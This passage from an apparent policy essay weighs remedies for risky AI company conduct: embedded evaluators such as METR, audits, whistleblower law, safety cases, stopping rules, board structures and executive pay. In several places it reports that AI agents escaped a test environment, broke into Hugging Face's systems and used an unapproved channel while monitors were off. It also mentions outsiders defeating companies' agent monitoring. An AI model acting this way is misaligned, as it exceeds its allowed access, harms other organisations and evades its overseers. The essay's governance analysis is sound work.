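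The company's burden of proof is also likely to be challenged, since criminal defendants do not usually have to prove that they were careful. Slabe places the burden on the company because it holds the evidence. A harder problem is that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution against a system with new abilities. Jurors who know that an accident happened may find almost any precaution inadequate, or they may acquit a company because it can produce thousands of pages of safety documents, whether or not its staff followed them. Kierans and colleagues think that voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, could help courts decide what is reasonable, though these would need frequent revision.

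The offence would also apply only after serious harm, so it would not cover a developer that skipped a vital test but by luck caused no such harm. Slabe says the damage from the July incidents was contained, so a high threshold for harm might exclude the case that prompted his proposal.

For the same reason, a fine for this offence would be a poor deterrent. If skipping a test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm, and half of such cases end in conviction, the company faces a one-in-2,000 chance of punishment. To outweigh a $38 million gain, the fine would have to be about $77 billion, more than the company's annual revenue. Slabe expects few convictions but hopes the offence will change how the industry behaves. That would depend on executives fearing a public trial or a court-ordered shutdown much more than the fine.

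## What each explanation implies for oversight and company governance

Courts usually judge a launch after it happens, but outside evaluators and independent directors can object beforehand. As with penalties, which of them would help most depends on why companies make dangerous decisions. The table pairs each explanation with the arrangements that suit it. The last column gives the likely result if a company adopts those arrangements but the main cause is something else.

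| Main cause | Arrangements that suit it | If the main cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from colleagues | Outsiders with different loyalties, and protection for staff who dissent | Outsiders see managers hurrying to beat a rival, but the managers still have a reason to hurry |
| Normalization | A log of every incident, and stopping rules fixed in advance | Managers under pressure change the rule, or decide that it does not cover the case |
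| Rationalization | Written reasons, reviewed by someone with no stake in the launch | Staff who see nothing wrong write sincere but mistaken reasons, and dishonest staff write reasons they don't believe |
| Incentive pressure | Changes to pay and ownership, and agreements among rivals | Engineers keep a bad habit whatever the company pays them |
| Individual malice | A board that can remove the leader | The next leader inherits the same deadlines, rivals and habits |

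Directors need stronger evidence to act on the malice explanation than to start an incident log, because a mistake can do more harm. An unnecessary log wastes a little staff time, but a board makes the danger worse if it mistakes a leader under pressure for a reckless one and so removes the most cautious person at the company.

### Evaluators with access like an employee's

People who have worked together for years may not notice what they have learned from one another, but embedded evaluators might notice it because their employer and reputation are outside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15, 2026 that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company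 equipment and can use its internal tools.

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

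Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its earlier terms were stricter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review. It did not block or redact the review, and they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

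In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Assessors can refuse a delay, but they may find that hard if they hope to work with OpenAI again.

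Even short periods of outside testing have uncovered problems. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders tried to defeat the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested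 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for research that AI has accelerated. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. On November 10, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

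The public wording has an innocent explanation, since the central estimate was below two and the company suspected that it was too high. The wording is also consistent with incentive pressure. Schweitzer and colleagues found that students lied most often when they had just missed a target, and a company just short of an unwelcome threshold has a similar reason to choose its words carefully. One sentence cannot show which explanation is right, but outsiders could not have raised the question without the private report.

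METR published a wider study on the same day. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast, but other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The study describes October, so it can't show whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

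Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. That warns readers, but a company with real trade secrets would remove much of the same material whether or not the findings were flattering. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

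Anthropic also controlled some of the questions. Midway through the evaluation, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answer would have embarrassed the company. An evaluator that can publish freely but cannot insist on an answer will be more reliable at catching mistakes by an honest company than at finding what a dishonest one is hiding.

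### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study its agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days on site from July 29. They raised problems with the data in their first two reports to OpenAI, and each time the company invited them back for two more days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and are unusually open about the limits.

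The amount of material was one limit. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, all very long. To read them all on site, each of the three researchers would have had to finish about 72 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the models' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100.

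The investigation's scope was a more serious limit. Press reports, including Fortune's, said it covered July 7 to 13. A footnote in the investigators' report gives June 26 as the start, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI also limited the investigation to what the agents did and why. Greenblatt's summary (2026) lists what this left out: how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's and others' systems, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The investigators therefore could not ask why on-call staff had let a test continue in June or why the tests ran without monitors, which are the decisions a theory of misconduct has to explain.

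The investigators also wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They say in a footnote that this affected their judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors would disclose this, and their candor is a reason to trust the report, but the footnote also shows that their interest in future invitations influenced how they wrote it.

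OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own investigation was still running and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. It also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But OpenAI chose both the advisers and the questions. After a plane crash in the United States, by contrast, a federal board decides what to investigate and can demand records from the airline. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI incidents. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress compel answers from Anthropic by subpoena.

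### Whether embedded outsiders come to share the company's views

Sutherland's theory also gives a reason to distrust embedded evaluators. If people pick up attitudes through frequent, long and close contact, outsiders who work beside a company's engineers every day should gradually come to think like them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was already too close to AI companies before it began working with Anthropic. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties, he writes, would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

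During the study, a member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Such offers will probably recur, because the companies want to hire people with the same skills as METR's staff.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside large banks, and the experience of banking gives some reason for concern. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation. The report was based on interviews, so it cannot show how much of the deference came from working inside the banks and how much came from the supervisors' own bosses.

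So far, METR's published work does not look like that of a captured evaluator. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR was also critical in November, after months of much closer contact. But evaluators who are losing their independence might keep publishing criticism while leaving out whatever would upset the company most, and readers would not notice the omission.

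Money is less of a problem than access. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the Hugging Face work. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. But it can do little of this work without the companies' permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relationships shaped how METR ran that exercise. METR also gave participants a "silent exit option" that let them leave quietly, so readers can't tell whether a company withdrew because it disliked what the evaluators were finding.

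Rotating evaluators every year or so would limit how much they absorb the company's outlook. It would also reduce their expertise, because newcomers need time to understand a company's systems. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A developer could keep some evaluators longer and have their most important tests repeated by a second team that has no contact with the developer's staff. If the two teams' conclusions increasingly differed over several years, that would be a sign of capture.

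### Outside audits

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

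The accord is voluntary, so ignoring it would be misconduct but not necessarily illegal. By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will be annual and begin in 2028.

An auditor has a reason to please whoever hires it. Arthur Andersen, for example, depended on Enron's fees. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely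 to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who pays them. It does not show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers made them together. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging a frontier model. A central fund would need several competent auditors to choose from, but few organisations can currently judge frontier models.

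Audits suit companies that know the rule and are tempted to break it. They are less effective against normalization, because an auditor who sees the same shortcut at every developer may come to regard it as standard practice. Even an honest auditor can approve almost anything if a company's framework requires only "appropriate" testing, so audits also depend on how well the company's commitments are written.

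### Protection for employees who object

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has violated SB 53, the developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

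California's whistleblower protection leaves out many of the people who might notice a problem. An engineer who works on making models more capable and has no responsibility for safety may not qualify. The law also doesn't list private evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so someone who tells a METR researcher embedded at the company could have less protection than someone who writes to the attorney general. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says that such contacts counted against him, which OpenAI denies. Legislators could close this second gap by adding embedded evaluators to the list.

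Evidence from other industries suggests that employees are a valuable source of information about misconduct but need more than a ban on retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 percent of them, more than the markets regulator or the companies' auditors. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities.

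Rewards seemed to encourage whistleblowing. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, which makes such cases common in health care. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry and 14 percent elsewhere. The two groups of companies differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. A reward for AI whistleblowers would need another source of money, because a dangerous launch that harms nobody leaves nothing to recover. The reward could be a fixed share of any fine, but a quarter of California's $1 million maximum is $250,000, far less than many AI researchers' stock is worth.

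Whistleblower protection works only if someone thinks the conduct is wrong. If a company hired people who already accepted the risk, or if everyone has come to see warnings as routine, nobody will use the reporting channel. A lack of reports could therefore mean either that the company is safe or that its staff don't see anything wrong with what it is doing.

### Safety cases, stopping rules and halt orders

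A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It forces people to write down their reasons before they act, which makes it a natural remedy for rationalization. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A safety case for a hacking test might look like this:

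1. The team makes a claim, such as "agents in this test cannot reach real companies' systems".
2. It gives the argument: the test environment blocks every known route out, and a monitor will alert staff within minutes if an agent finds another.
3. It attaches evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out and a drill in which the monitor caught a planted escape.
4. It names the facts that would defeat the claim, such as any agent using an unapproved channel.
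5. A reviewer who gains nothing from the test looks for gaps and can refuse permission.

OpenAI's tests in July would have had trouble at the second and fourth steps, because the monitors were not running and agents had already used an unapproved channel.

Safety cases can themselves become a ritual. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, and that they had missed the dangers that led to the fire. When a team starts by assuming that a system is safe, its safety case only rationalizes that assumption. Normalization can also undermine a safety case, because a team will not list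 a danger that it no longer recognizes.

If normalization explains the conduct, the better remedy is a rule that the group cannot adjust as it goes along. A developer could record every unexpected action by an agent and compare it with the original standard rather than the last exception. It could also decide in advance that certain events automatically stop a test. If 200 such events occurred each year and each stop cost $50,000 in lost time, the rule would cost $10 million a year. It would be worthwhile if it prevented one incident a year that cost more.

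OpenAI can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but the delay in July was in deciding to act. About eight days passed between the agents' first entry into Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to connect them to it. In June, staff who knew of suspicious activity advised against stopping. The ability to halt quickly would have changed little unless a rule had required someone to use it or someone outside the team had been able to.

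If incentive pressure is the cause, managers may rewrite a stopping rule when following it becomes expensive. Safety frameworks are easy to change. Anthropic, for example, removed its promise to pause unilaterally. A company that wanted to guard against this could require an outside body's consent to weaken a rule and a delay before any change takes effect. These requirements would also make it harder to correct a useless rule, so the delay should be short for changes that make a rule stricter.

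### Independent boards and amoral drift

If malice explains the misconduct, the company needs a board that can find out what a leader is doing and remove that leader permanently. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but they could not make the dismissal last because staff threatened to leave. Boards can also lack information. In Armstrong's role-play, a duty to customers and employees changed directors' decisions only when the directors also saw estimates of the harm.

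Several developers have adopted unusual structures to protect their missions from investors. In the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI also has a safety committee that can stop a release. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk report, but had not done so for the August report, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such reviews would burden the trustees little and give them information that does not come from management.

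Critics doubt that such structures can hold. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way a company can lose its ethical commitments even though most of its owners share them. For example, a company's shares might be worth $100 while its safety programme costs $10 a share. A buyer could offer $105 a share, planning to end the programme and own shares worth $110. A small shareholder might be willing to give up $10 a share to keep the programme, but one person's refusal to sell would not stop the takeover. Each shareholder would therefore sell for a $5 gain, and the programme would end.

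*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), published in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. At these companies, the pressure comes less from takeovers than from the investors and key employees they could not operate without. Even without a vote, these groups can make a mission hard to defend, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Anthropic's trust also has a formal weakness, because the company said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

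Events at other developers partly support the criticism. CNBC reported in 2025 that by May 2024 xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to consider the public good. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure. But changes in structure don't show that conduct changed. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, after it had restructured, and Meta, which never had such a structure, ranked above xAI in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. A fair test of amoral drift would compare a company's safety decisions before and after it weakened its structure, using similar decisions at a company that kept its structure as a control.

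The criticism is about incentive pressure, which explains why a remedy for malice may fail. A board can replace a reckless leader, but if the company cannot survive without the next round of investment, the replacement will face the same choice. If malice is the cause, a structure that shields leaders from investors could make things worse, because it might protect a bad leader from the only people able to remove them.

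### Pay and agreements among rivals

Changing what executives earn is the most direct response to incentive pressure inside a company. Suppose an executive will receive a $5 million bonus for an early launch, but can get it only by skipping a test. If the company holds the bonus back for three years and has a 50 percent chance of discovering the skipped test in that time, the threat of cancelling the bonus only halves her expected gain, to $2.5 million. To remove the gain, the company would also have to take another $5 million that she would otherwise keep if it discovered the skipped test.

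Microsoft, which also publishes a safety framework, is one example. After serious security breaches, it said in 2024 that it would base part of its senior executives' pay on progress in security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus that year, and received about $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would have been due. Research on other industries is fairly encouraging. *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria in executive compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) found that companies that tied executive pay to social and environmental goals later had lower emissions. These companies may have been planning to improve anyway, though the researchers tried to account for this.

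When bonuses depend on safety, it matters how safety is measured. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The company then paid its executives part of their safety bonuses and told shareholders that, by its own measures, the year had been its best for safety. It later said the wording might have been insensitive, and the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. The measures counted accidents and their potential severity across the whole company, so one catastrophe could have little effect on the overall result if there were few other accidents.

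Paying a developer's executives for a low number of incidents would give them a reason to stop reporting incidents or looking for them. Paying for things that outsiders can verify, such as completing every promised test and answering an evaluator's questions on time, would be safer. Such pay would not deter an engineer who skips a step out of habit, or a billionaire founder who opposes a safeguard on principle.

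Changes to pay also cannot remove pressure from rivals. Two racing developers can rely on an agreement to complete their tests only if each can see how long the other tested. Embedded evaluators could supply that information. Amodei called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, could confirm that each had kept an agreement without revealing either's secrets to the other.

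Such an agreement would need some protection from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to coordinate what they sell and when. It would also have to include enough developers that an outsider could not take the lead. It would help only companies that want to be careful but fear falling behind. A dishonest developer would sign, let its rivals slow down, and hide its fastest work from the evaluators.
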